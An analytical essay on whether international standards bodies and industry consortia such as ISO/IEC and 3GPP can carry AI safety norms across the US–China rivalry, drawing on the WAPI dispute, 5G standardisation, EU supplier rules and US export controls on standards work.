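# Can industry consortia and standards bodies carry AI safety norms across rival states?

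## What standards bodies and consortia do, and how to tell whether a norm has spread

A technical standard is a written rule that no law requires firms to follow. Some standards specify the size of a shipping container or how a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network. Others set out how a company should manage its data security or pollution. Private organisations write many international standards. Two of them, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), account for 85 per cent of international standards for manufactured goods, according to the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011).

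Researchers have asked whether the same organisations could spread safety norms for artificial intelligence, which are shared expectations that, for example, a developer will test a model for dangerous abilities before release or report accidents. This is difficult because the United States and China, which both have leading developers, are rivals over the technology. Rivals have worked together on technical standards before. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, which meant that most exports to the company required a licence. A year later the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) observed that Huawei still took part in standards organisations alongside American companies. Whether safety norms can spread in the same way depends largely on how much a firm gives up by following them and whether anyone notices when it stops.

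### Standards bodies and industry consortia

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one from each of some 170 countries, and no company or individual can join. A firm that wants to shape an ISO standard therefore works through its own country's body, and these bodies differ a good deal. *Standards for AI Governance* (Peter Cihon, 2019) explains that any American materially affected by the work may join the US committee on AI standards. China's member is the Standardisation Administration, a state agency that also sets the country's overall strategy on standards, according to Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations.

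A standard passes through several rounds of drafting and voting. Under ISO and IEC procedures (ISO/IEC 2026), a proposal goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, nominate experts. Those experts write the draft, and ISO expects them to act as independent specialists rather than as national delegates. The countries on the committee then comment on successive drafts until the chair judges that they have reached consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair has to hear a country that keeps objecting and try in good faith to resolve the objection, but consensus doesn't require unanimity, so the country has no veto.

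Up to two ballots follow, one of twelve weeks and one of six. In joint ISO/IEC committees, such as the one on AI, each country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If 24 participating countries vote and nobody else does, it takes seven no votes to block a standard, so neither the United States nor China can block it alone. ISO/IEC also disregard negative votes submitted without technical comments, so a government that dislikes a standard because a rival proposed it has to give a technical reason for voting no.

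In an industry consortium, companies join directly, pay fees and agree specifications or practices under rules they set themselves, including rules on whom to admit. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, is one example. According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2021), commercial members make up more than 90 per cent of consortium membership in information and communications technology. Some organisations fall in between. The IEEE, an engineers' professional association whose standards arm wrote the Wi-Fi protocols, let any interested person join most of its working groups on AI ethics when Cihon wrote, but only organisations with a paid corporate membership could help design its AI ethics certificates. A specification can also begin in a small private group and later move to an international body, a route Cihon recommends for some AI standards.

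For rival states, the most important difference between standards bodies and consortia is probably who can join. ISO and IEC give every national body, including a rival's, the right to take part in committee work unless they suspend it, whereas a consortium can choose not to invite the rival's companies.

### Why firms follow voluntary standards

The simplest motive for following a standard is compatibility, because a phone that can call only phones of its own make is of little use. Firms also follow standards because large buyers expect it. Multinational companies ask their contractors to meet international standards, and managers at the US Department of Defense write them into software contracts and judge the contractor's performance against them. A certificate can improve a firm's standing with regulators and customers. Cihon notes that following a recognised standard can also help a company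 defend itself in a lawsuit and lower its insurance premiums.

Law makes some voluntary standards nearly obligatory. Regulators in many countries, including China, cite international standards in their own rules. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade goes further and requires member states to use an international standard when they regulate a product, if a suitable one exists. The agreement is a weak way to hold the United States and China to the same AI standards, though it could in principle do so. It covers products and the processes tied to them, but not research inside a laboratory, and its members have successfully resolved few disputes under it. It also lets a state depart from an international standard when an urgent national security problem arises, and two governments in a technological rivalry could invoke that exception without much difficulty.

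All these motives are strongest close to a sale. Four research institutes, FHI, FLI, CLTC and CFI, told NIST, the US government's standards agency, that market demand for AI standards probably understates the need for them in safety research and development, where no customer is asking for a certificate.

### Interoperability standards and safety standards

An interoperability standard lets products work together, so each firm gains by using what the others use. A firm that follows a safety standard gives something up to reduce a risk that falls partly on other people. Cihon, drawing on earlier work in international relations, calls the two "network standards" and "enforced standards". Two small games with invented payoffs show the difference. In each cell, the first number is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

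| Interoperability standard | B uses standard X | B uses standard Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses standard X** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses standard Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both firms use X, each gets 3, and a firm that switches to Y alone drops to 1. The same holds in reverse if both use Y. Once they match, neither gains by switching alone, so neither has to monitor the other. They may still fight hard over which standard to use, because the firm whose patents go into it can earn a great deal from them, but the loser still does better by matching than by going alone. The incentive to match is weaker for a firm whose home market is so large that it can do nearly as well without foreign partners. In the table, its 1 would be closer to 3.

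| Safety standard | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the safety standard requires months of testing before a product goes on sale. If both firms comply, each gets 3. If only one skips the tests, it reaches the market first and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both skip them, each gets 2, since both live with the risk. Firm A gains 1 by skipping the tests whatever firm B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B complies and 2 instead of 1 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice. Both therefore skip the tests and get 2 each, although both would prefer 3, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

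A penalty, such as exclusion from a market, can change this by taking an amount *p* from any firm that defects. Defecting then yields 4 − *p* against a firm that complies and 2 − *p* against one that does not, while complying still yields 3 and 1. Complying is better in both cases when *p* is greater than 1. A reward worth more than 1 that goes only to compliant firms has the same effect.

The penalty applies only if someone catches the defector. If the chance of detection is *d*, the expected penalty is *d* × *p*, and a firm does better by complying only if *p* is greater than 1/*d*. If inspectors catch one defector in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, the highest payoff in the table. If they catch none, no penalty is large enough to make complying the better choice.

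The penalty also has to reach both firms. Suppose only A's government enforces the standard, with a penalty of 1.5. A complies, B defects, and the firms get 1 and 4, which leaves A worse off than if neither had complied. DuPont faced something like this when the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals. Cihon recounts that the company then lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would carry the same burden. Between hostile states, the threat of losing a market also does not deter a firm that the other government has already shut out.

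Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes manage without an outside enforcer. If each firm complies for as long as the other does, and defects for good after the first breach, cheating earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, while complying earns 3 every round. Complying is then the better choice if a firm values each round at least half as much as the one before it. A developer that believes the next model will settle the race does not value later rounds that highly. This arrangement, like the penalty, also depends on each side seeing what the other does.

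For AI, it is hard to see whether companies follow a norm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, as an immature science. Changes in the wording of a prompt can significantly alter the results, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests for the British government, has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An outsider can easily read a company's frontier safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers the company tests for, but it is much harder to confirm that the tests took place and were any good.

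Some safety rules also belong in the first table. Cihon classes ISO's data security standard with the network standards because firms adopt it as good practice and benefit from working the same way as their business partners. The classification depends on who bears the cost and who benefits, whatever the standard's subject.

### Cihon's case for AI

Cihon's 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute remains the fullest argument for pursuing AI safety through standards bodies. He worries that countries competing for AI companies will relax oversight. A new treaty organisation might prevent that, but standards bodies already exist and have long experience getting experts who disagree to settle on a common text. Other institutions then enforce the text through purchasing rules, regulation and trade law. A multinational that has to meet a standard in one large market may find it cheaper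 to apply it everywhere. It then has a reason to press other governments to impose the same standard on its local competitors.

He also expects standards to build trust. A laboratory that publicly commits to a known standard gives competitors some information about its practices without handing over its research. He cites the environmental management standard ISO 14001, which had reached 171 countries by 2017, as evidence that firms will pay for a benefit that goes partly to others. He had reason to think both rivals would take part, because a Chinese white paper of 2018 and a US executive order of February 2019 each made international AI standards a priority.

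Most of these levers act on things that companies sell, but some of the danger in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) arises during development, before any sale. Cihon acknowledges this, writing that standards for fundamental research are without precedent and that one for safety in basic research and development is unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers. Researchers were mostly absent from the standards committees, and of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft then sat on the American committee and none sat on the British one. Five years later, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still found it unclear what people meant by "standards" for frontier safety. It also repeated Cihon's observation that the international work had mostly concerned market efficiency and ethics,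 so it is not independent evidence on that point.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose enforcing AI standards differently, by certifying whole jurisdictions against them as part of a global system of licensing and liability. That might supply the missing penalty, but rival governments would have to consent, and standards bodies were attractive because they seemed able to work without much government consent. Cihon's argument looks strongest for AI products that cross borders and weakest for what happens inside a laboratory.

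### Who wins when private bodies write the rules

Cihon mostly treats standards as the solution to a shared problem, while Büthe and Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers*, ask who wins and who loses. They argue that governments handed rule-making to private international bodies partly because regulators lacked the expertise and resources to do it themselves. One recognised body came to dominate in accounting, and a pair, ISO and IEC, came to dominate in manufactured goods, so disputes over the rules moved inside those bodies. Büthe and Mattli studied these disputes through surveys of more than two thousand firms and over two hundred interviews.

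They conclude that a firm's influence depends on how well its home state's standards organisations fit the international one, not on that state's economic power. What matters in particular is whether the domestic organisations tell firms early about new work and bring the country's interests to a single position before the vote. European institutions do both for product standards, and European interests tend to prevail at ISO and IEC. American institutions do both in finance, and American interests tend to prevail in the international accounting rules. Economic power alone does not easily explain why American interests tend to prevail in accounting but not in product standards, since the same economy backs them in both.

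Daniel Drezner defends the raw-power theory in *All Politics Is Global*. According to Bach's (2007) review, he argues that great powers decide because only states with large internal markets can offer big enough rewards and punishments. Büthe and Mattli's evidence counts against this for the transatlantic disputes that dominate their findings, where they report that "states play little role". Their findings are harder to apply to China. Rühlig and ten Brink (2021), in *The Externalization of China's Technical Standardization Approach*, call the Chinese approach state-centric and contrast it with Europe's coordinated private self-regulation. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs adds that states generally have rediscovered technical standards as a source of power.

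This objection defeats the claim that governments stay in the background, but part of the theory survives. A state agency that sets strategy, approves projects and casts the vote is well placed to learn of new work early and to present a single position, so Büthe and Mattli's own reasoning would predict Chinese gains at ISO. Because the theory is about who gets to write a standard, it explains less about whether the firms that lost the argument then comply, or what happens once a government decides that its companies should not share a committee with a rival's.

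### Adoption, implementation and four questions

A firm adopts a standard when it signs up to it or obtains a certificate, and implements the standard when it changes what it does. A firm that signs or certifies and then carries on as before has adopted the standard symbolically. Firms are tempted to do this because they can gain reputation and customers by signing, without bearing the cost of the practice. In the safety game, a firm that signs and quietly defects gets the payoff of 4, plus whatever the certificate is worth. Cihon saw this danger in the IEEE's planned ethics certificates, since it was not clear how far anyone outside the certified firm would verify them.

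Companies that already meet a standard have the least reason to refuse it, so even a long list of honest signatories may reflect no change in behavior. To show that a standard changed a firm's conduct, researchers have to compare that conduct with the firm's earlier practice, or with that of similar firms that did not sign, and then rule out other causes such as a new law.

Checks on compliance, called conformity assessment, vary as much as the standards do. Some firms only declare that they comply. Others pay an outside auditor, who may return periodically. Sometimes a whistleblower's report or a visible failure prompts an investigation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that firms do not know which of the many AI principles, frameworks and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check them. A company that wants an easy certificate can take advantage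 of this confusion.

Four questions, put to each case in turn, separate a norm that has spread from one that has only collected signatures:

1. *Who joined?* The list has to include firms from both sides of the rivalry, and among them the firms whose conduct creates the risk. A consortium can have an impressive membership and still stop at the border.
2. *What did firms do differently?* Good evidence is a cost that a firm would otherwise have avoided, such as a refused order, a delayed release or a repaired plant.
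3. *How could an outsider check?* A public audit report allows more than a certificate does, and a certificate more than a company's word. It also matters whether a checker from one bloc can enter a site in the other.
4. *What happened when the states fell out?* The two games lead to different expectations. An interoperability standard should hold for as long as firms still want to sell into the same markets. A safety standard should weaken sooner, once inspectors can no longer cross the border or one side has no market access left to lose.

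## Mobile and Wi-Fi standards between China and the West

In the 2000s China tried to run wireless networks on its own standards, one for Wi-Fi security and one for mobile phones. The Wi-Fi standard led to a trade dispute with the United States, and China lost a vote on it at ISO. For mobile phones, Chinese companies ended up writing a single worldwide standard with their American and European competitors. They still work together on it, although several Western governments have since restricted Chinese network equipment.

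### WAPI, China's Wi-Fi security standard

The IEEE's 802.11i standard specifies how a Wi-Fi network checks who is connecting and encrypts what they send. China developed an alternative called WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), and in 2003 the government announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to support it. According to slides by Ellinger (2006), a foreign manufacturer would also have had to partner with one of 11 Chinese companies. WAPI's cipher was still classified, so foreign firms could not build it from published documents and would have depended on a Chinese partner, perhaps a competitor, for a central part of the product.

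The US State Department objected, and China postponed the rule. EE Times reported that China agreed not to make WAPI mandatory and then asked ISO to fast-track it as an international standard. The IEEE's 802.11i was also on the fast track. When ISO moved WAPI to a slower track, the Chinese delegation walked out of a committee meeting in Sulzbach, Germany, and accused ISO of favouring the American standard. After more meetings in 2005, ISO and IEC put the two proposals to parallel ballots.

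Voting on WAPI ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006, according to the ISO/IEC draft, *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005). InformationWeek, citing documents obtained by EE Times, reported that only 22 per cent of members supported WAPI, while 86 per cent supported 802.11i. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* put WAPI's support at eight of 25 members, or 32 per cent, perhaps because it counted a different group of members. Both figures are far below the two-thirds that a draft needs. Many voters were concerned that the Chinese security protocols were not open enough. According to the Linux Wireless wiki, China declassified the cipher only in January 2006, more than halfway through the ballot.

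The Chinese group behind WAPI alleged a "conspiracy" led by Intel and the IEEE and asked ISO to investigate, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. The technical objection to WAPI is hard to separate from the commercial one. A secret cipher is a good reason to vote against a security standard, but companies already selling 802.11i products also had an obvious interest in the result.

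After WAPI lost the vote, the official Xinhua news agency reported that China would keep using it at home, according to the Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006). In a 2009 position paper, the China National Body stated that 802.11i would not enter the Chinese national standard, even though ISO had adopted it. China submitted WAPI to ISO again that October, and in January 2010 a majority voted in favour. ISO usually updates its Wi-Fi standard from the IEEE's work, and the main opponents, the US and British standards bodies, feared that a separate Chinese addition would not stay consistent with that work. WAPI did not become an international standard.

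American pressure therefore stopped the planned mandate but could not make China give up its national standard. ISO could not do so either, because it has no power over what a member state uses at home.

### From separate 3G standards to one 5G standard

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks used several incompatible radio standards. European operators used W-CDMA, some American ones used CDMA2000, and China Mobile used TD-SCDMA, which China had developed. Baron and Kanevskaia's chapter *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) describes TD-SCDMA as part of a long-running policy to reduce dependence on foreign technology, on which Chinese firms had to pay royalties. FierceWireless' *China's wireless encryption standard rejected* gave the same motive for WAPI.

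The split narrowed in the fourth generation. Operators around the world adopted LTE, a standard written by a consortium called the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). LTE has two modes, which separate sending from receiving either by frequency or by time. China promoted the time-based mode, TD-LTE. TD-LTE was part of the common standard, and a single phone could support both modes, so listing it among China's alternatives to Western standards, as Baron and Kanevskaia do, seems too strong. For 5G, 3GPP wrote one set of specifications that operators in China and the West both use.

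The rivals kept to shared standards partly because these gave manufacturers a larger market. One aim of 3GPP's specifications is "global roaming and circulation of terminals" (3GPP, 2026), and a manufacturer that follows them can spread the cost of one design over many countries. China's home market was large enough to support TD-SCDMA, but companies such as Huawei also wanted to sell abroad.

Patents also gave Chinese firms a reason to take part in 3GPP, because a company whose invention becomes part of the standard can collect royalties from others that make compatible equipment. Under 3GPP's rules, its partner bodies should encourage licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so that competitors can use the technology if they pay. A firm that left would lose its influence over which inventions went into the next version, and would still owe royalties on other companies'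 patents whenever it sold compatible phones. Chinese policy also changed, and now encourages companies to help write international standards.

This kind of standard needs little policing. Anyone can read the specifications, and if a phone departs from them on a point the network depends on, it will not connect properly and the manufacturer's customers will soon notice.

### How 3GPP decides

3GPP is a joint project of seven standards bodies, two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. It is not a legal entity. A company joins through one of these bodies but acts for itself, unlike at ISO, where it has to work through a national delegation. Each member promises to contribute to the work and to use the results "to the extent feasible".

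Engineers in working groups write the specifications, each group handling one part of the system, such as the radio link. Companies submit proposals and revise them until the chair finds consensus, which 3GPP defines much as ISO does. A larger technical group then approves the specification, and the seven partner bodies turn it into their own standards. If a small minority keeps objecting, the chair can declare a "working agreement" and let work continue on the majority's approach. Any member may challenge the agreement, which then needs 71 per cent of the votes cast to stand. If it falls short, the group has to undo the changes.

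The same 71 per cent threshold applies to other technical votes. Each member has one vote, but a large corporation can hold many memberships through its subsidiaries. Since 2024 the rules have limited each corporate group to 16 votes in a ballot, with no more than eight through any one partner body. If 100 members vote, 30 can defeat a proposal, so a group that uses all 16 of its votes would still need 14 more from other companies to block it.

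3GPP members seldom vote on technical questions. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists only 17 such ballots between March 2021 and May 2025, compared with more than a hundred elections for chairs and vice-chairs. Most of the bargaining happens before anyone votes, so the chair's judgment about consensus is important.

If a regulator requires a feature in its own country, 3GPP also includes it in the specifications as an option, and the technical groups are not supposed to debate whether it belongs there. This probably helps keep political disputes out of the meetings. It also means the engineers do not judge whether a government's requirement is a good one, so the procedure would be a poor model for a safety standard meant to hold every country to the same minimum.

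### Who attends and who chairs

American officials have worried that Chinese companies could take over this process. Christopher Krebs, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, told the Senate that representatives of foreign companies, including Huawei and China Mobile, held "key leadership positions" on the bodies that set 5G standards. He warned that they might steer 3GPP towards standards that favoured their employers.

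To find out how people get these posts, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, collected 310,685 attendance records covering 43,209 people. The records come from 3GPP and from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, and end in 2019. The researchers matched each person with an employer, patents and past attendance, and worked out where people lived from telephone country codes and similar clues. For 3GPP in 2014–2017, they found the following shares:

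| Place of residence | Share of attendees | Share of chairs |
|---|---|---|
| China | 19% | 8% |
| Europe | 34% | 59% |
| North America | 24% | 17% |
| Japan | 8% | 10% |
| South Korea | 8% | 1% |
| Rest of the world | 7% | 5% |

People living in China were thus much less common among chairs than among attendees. But the table understates Chinese companies' presence, because it counts a Huawei engineer living in Germany as European. When people are counted by employer, Huawei sent more than any other organisation to 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group in the most recent years of data in Baron and Kanevskaia's chapter. This was the first time one company had led all three. Huawei also held more than its share of chairs, as large companies generally do. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm also held many chairs at 3GPP.

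The researchers then asked whether people became chairs because of their employer or their own record. They took 110 appointments at 3GPP and compared each new chair with the others who had attended the same group in the previous year. Their estimates imply that the odds of appointment were about 3.6 times as high for an employee of one of the five most active companies, including Huawei, as for someone from a company outside the top 20. That figure fell to about 2.1 after they adjusted for the person's experience and patents, and to about 1.25 after they also adjusted for how heavily the employer invested in standards work. The separate estimates behind the last two figures are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

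Researchers also followed people who changed jobs. Moving to a leading company improved a person's chance of becoming a chair at the IETF, where people take part as individuals and in theory set aside their employer's interests, but did not consistently do so at 3GPP.

This is fairly good evidence that a company can't simply install whomever it likes as a 3GPP chair. It is weaker evidence that money doesn't matter, because a company can pay for its staff to gain the relevant experience over years of meetings, or hire people who already have it. Huawei recruited far more experienced participants than any other company, which is why Baron and Kanevskaia expect its share of leadership posts to grow. Qualcomm and Intel helped fund the research centre where Baron worked, but neither company has an obvious interest in playing down Huawei's influence.

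### Do leadership posts give a country control?

Leadership posts would give China control only if Chinese chairs put the state's wishes ahead of their duty to the group and the other members couldn't stop them. Chairs do have some power, since they manage the agenda, decide when a group has reached consensus and can delay a discussion. But a 3GPP chair can't adopt a specification alone, and any member can object to a biased ruling and appeal to the project's coordination group. If 30 per cent of a working group's members ask for it, the group holds a secret ballot on dismissing the chair, and dismissal requires 71 per cent of the votes.

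In 2025, 3GPP also tightened its rules on who may hold these posts. Normally, no more than two of a working group's three leaders may now come from companies based in the territory of the same partner body. A group that has had two such leaders for four years must then have no more than one for the next four. The limits depend on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid them by nominating a candidate through a European subsidiary. The same limits apply to European companies, and Europeans held most of the chairs in 2014–2017.

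The situation is different at ISO and IEC, where countries vote. The United States Studies Centre found that China had increased its leadership positions in their technical committees between five and 17 times over a few decades and had overtaken the major Western powers. But the Atlantic Council, in *Standardizing the future* (2021), judged Chinese representation in standards bodies "far from reaching a disproportionate level". Both findings can be true because a country that starts with very few posts can multiply them many times before its share becomes excessive. Baron and Kanevskaia's chapter cites figures showing that growth had slowed by 2020. That year China held 75 chair and vice-chair posts at ISO and IEC, up from 73 a year earlier, while the number of committee secretariats it ran fell from 88 to 75.

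None of these counts measures what chairs do once in office. Nobody in this literature compares specifications from Chinese-led groups with those from other groups, which would test control more directly. The disputes that Baron and Kanevskaia cite show that a chair's neutrality can be in doubt whatever the chair's nationality. In one, an American company, TruePosition, sued the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson over the conduct of 3GPP's standards work, although 3GPP's own governing bodies found no breach of procedure. Baron and Kanevskaia call fears of a Chinese takeover "premature" but consider the safeguards fragile, because they rely on people setting aside the interests of the companies that pay them. Their assessment seems about right for 3GPP. The case for concern is stronger at ISO and IEC, where a government can coordinate its country's position, though WAPI's defeat shows that state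 backing does not guarantee votes.

### A shared standard and banned equipment

Western governments began to restrict Huawei's equipment while the company was still helping to write the 5G standard. In 2019, the United States prohibited federal agencies from buying certain Chinese telecoms equipment and put Huawei on the Entity List. Its communications regulator issued a further order in 2022. In Europe, a set of common security measures called the 5G toolbox guided governments on suppliers they considered risky.

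The shared standard gave Huawei no protection against this because its purpose is to ensure that one company's equipment works with another's. Meeting the standard cannot show that a supplier has left no hidden way into the network, or that it would refuse an order from its government to help with spying. Some governments tried to settle these doubts by inspecting the equipment, and others banned it. The standard may even have made a ban easier to consider, since an operator that removes Huawei's equipment can buy compatible equipment from Ericsson or Nokia, and its customers can keep their phones.

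Replacing equipment is still expensive. In October 2026 the chief executives of 17 European operators warned that a proposed EU law requiring them to remove high-risk equipment could drain the money they need for 5G and 6G networks, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which opposes the law, but the operators have their own obvious reason to object to the cost.

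Chinese and American standards bodies still work together in 3GPP. Its seven partner bodies agreed in December 2023 to develop 6G there, and the rules in force since January 2026 list both the Chinese and the American body as partners.

### Europe limits who decides

The European Union has started to restrict foreign influence in its standards bodies. It recognises three, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and ETSI is also the European partner in 3GPP. Companies from outside Europe can join ETSI and vote. Under Regulation 2022/2480, adopted in December 2022, only delegates of national standards bodies may take the main decisions on standards that the European Commission has requested, such as whether to accept the request and adopt the finished text. Foreign companies may still help to draft these standards.

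A January 2026 proposal to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act would go further. According to the law firm CMS, it would let the Commission designate countries that pose a cybersecurity concern, using non-technical criteria such as whether local law makes companies report software flaws to the state in advance. Suppliers linked to a designated country would generally count as high-risk. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove these suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to the legislative tracker BILL. High-risk suppliers could also lose the right to take part in European standardisation, according to another law firm, COBALT.

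The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the proposal as a whole but asked the Commission to open a dialogue on excluding high-risk suppliers from the committees that write cybersecurity standards. China's trade-promotion agency objected more broadly, calling the draft discriminatory and contrary to World Trade Organization rules (Global Times, *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules*, 2026).

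By the end of November 2026, the member states had reportedly dropped the power to designate whole countries. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) added that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. Dropping that power does not by itself settle whether individual suppliers could lose their seats on standards committees.

Even such a ban would probably not remove Huawei from 3GPP. A company needs to belong to only one of the seven partner bodies, so Huawei could still take part through the Chinese one if ETSI expelled it. European committees would then write their cybersecurity standards without Huawei, but its engineers would still help write the 6G specifications that European operators will use.

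## US export controls and the right to sit in a standards meeting

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control technical information as well as goods and software. An American engineer who explains an unpublished design to an employee of a foreign company may therefore be exporting it, even if both are in the same room in the United States. IEEE (2019) warned its members that an email or a conversation could count as a transfer, and that violations could lead to large fines or prison. When the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, American engineers had to ask whether they could still speak freely in meetings that Huawei attended.

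The department has since allowed most work on public standards. It is much less clear whether the rules allow confidential safety work, such as sharing hidden tests of AI models.

### How a conversation becomes an export

Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on the Entity List. To add a company, they need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy (Federal Register, 2025). They can add a company by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one.

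Anyone who wants to send a listed company something "subject to the EAR" then generally needs a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Information that anyone can obtain and freely pass on counts as published and is not subject to the EAR, so a finished standard on a public website causes no difficulty, but a draft can if it has not been published. *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, a Linux Foundation guide for open-source developers, points out that programmers usually post each change to open-source software at once. Standards engineers, however, may first compare several approaches in private and publish only the one they agree on.

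How strictly BIS controls unpublished information depends on its content. The Commerce Control List names technologies and gives reasons for controlling each, such as national security, regional stability or anti-terrorism. Items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons face some of the lightest restrictions. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99. EAR99 items rarely need a licence for ordinary customers, but the licence requirement for a company on the Entity List usually covers them too, so even routine technical discussion with Huawei became risky once it was added to that list.

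### Huawei's listing and the consortia's response

The Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to its Entity List on 16 May 2019. Six days later BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep working with Huawei on 5G standards in a "duly recognized" standards body. Engineers who worked on Wi-Fi or memory cards had no such assurance, and because the licence specifically mentioned 5G, some of them wondered whether the government had forbidden work with Huawei on all other standards.

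More than two dozen American standards groups, including the Ethernet Alliance and the HDMI Forum, asked the department for an answer (Hill, *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions*). The groups wrote that some consortia had suspended Huawei as a precaution and others had confined it to non-technical activities. They feared that foreign companies would stop bringing work to American consortia and that Huawei, if shut out, would back competing standards.

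The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards organisations, thought that the government had never restricted open standards work. It argued that ISO committees treat what members share as public, since participants have no duty to keep it confidential. ANSI relied on guidance it had received in 2012 and 2015 from the US sanctions office, which applies different rules from the agency that handles export controls. A cautious lawyer at a consortium with confidential drafts could reasonably have wanted further assurance.

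Huawei disappeared from several membership lists in late May 2019 and soon reappeared. Android Authority (2019) found it back on the lists of the Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products, and JEDEC, which sets standards for microelectronics. A Huawei representative told the same outlet that the SD Association, the memory-card group, had only "temporarily modified" the company's membership (*HUAWEI was reinstated in the SD Association (Updated)*, 2019). But being listed did not necessarily mean returning to the technical work. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2019) said on 29 May that it had kept Huawei as a member but temporarily restricted its participation in activities covered by the US government's order. FIRST, an association of computer security teams, suspended Huawei later that year.

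IEEE went further than the law required. On 22 May it stopped Huawei employees from editing or peer-reviewing papers for its journals, perhaps because reviewers see manuscripts before publication. The China Computer Federation replied that it would suspend all dealings with IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. IEEE asked the US government for clarification and learned that export controls did not apply to its publishing work, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported. It lifted the restriction on 2 June.

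IEEE's revised guidance allowed employees of a listed company to submit and review papers, speak at public conferences and vote in leadership meetings. They could also join technical email lists that were open or had a public archive. IEEE told members to ask their own lawyers about private conversations.

### The rules of 2020, 2022 and 2024

BIS replaced its temporary licence with a series of rules, each broader than the one before.

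| Measure | Who could receive information | What they could receive | In what setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary licence, May 2019 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Information needed for 5G standards | A recognised standards body |
| Rule of June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Technology that was EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons | A standards organisation that met a US government definition |
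| Rule of September 2022 | Most companies on the Entity List | The same, plus software and certain cryptography | Work on any standard that participants intended to publish |
| Rule of July 2024 | Anyone, including military end users and others under separate restrictions | The same as in 2022 | Work on a published standard, or one that participants intend to publish |

BIS's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) took its definition of a standards organisation from a government circular on voluntary consensus bodies, and many consortia were unsure whether they qualified. The rule also covered only Huawei, while BIS kept adding other companies to the list. As a result, American companies stayed out of some meetings for fear of breaking the law by accident, according to *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* from CSIS, a Washington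 think tank.

In 2022 BIS dropped its definition of a standards organisation and based the rule on the activity instead. *Commerce Levels Playing Field to Support U.S. Stakeholder Participation* (2022), BIS's press release for the rule, described it as applying to everyone on the Entity List, but it applied only to companies whose licence requirement rested on one section of the regulations. Since June 2020 BIS had added more than 400 entities under other sections, and an American engineer could not easily tell whether a company at a meeting was one of them.

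BIS reported in its July 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, that American companies had "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies", partly because companies on the Entity List other than Huawei were taking part. It also said that standards organisations had come to see the United States as a less than ideal place to meet. One organisation told BIS that its legal department would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

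This is credible because the agency that wrote the controls admitted it, but BIS did not say how many companies had withdrawn or from which meetings. It had received nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule, mostly from organisations that wanted looser controls. Attendance records like those Baron and Kanevskaia collected could test the claim, but theirs end in 2019. Such records would also miss engineers who attended but kept quiet.

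### The test since July 2024

Under the 2024 rule, technology or software that someone releases for a "standards-related activity" is not subject to the EAR if it meets two conditions. The first, the item condition, concerns what the person releases. It must be one of the following:

- an EAR99 item;
- an item that the Control List controls for anti-terrorism reasons only;
- certain software or technology for developing, producing or using cryptographic functions.

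In October 2024 BIS added some software and technology for commercial satellites and spacecraft, as BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity*, the official text, shows.

The publication condition requires either that the standard is already published or that the activity takes place with the intent that the resulting standard will be published.

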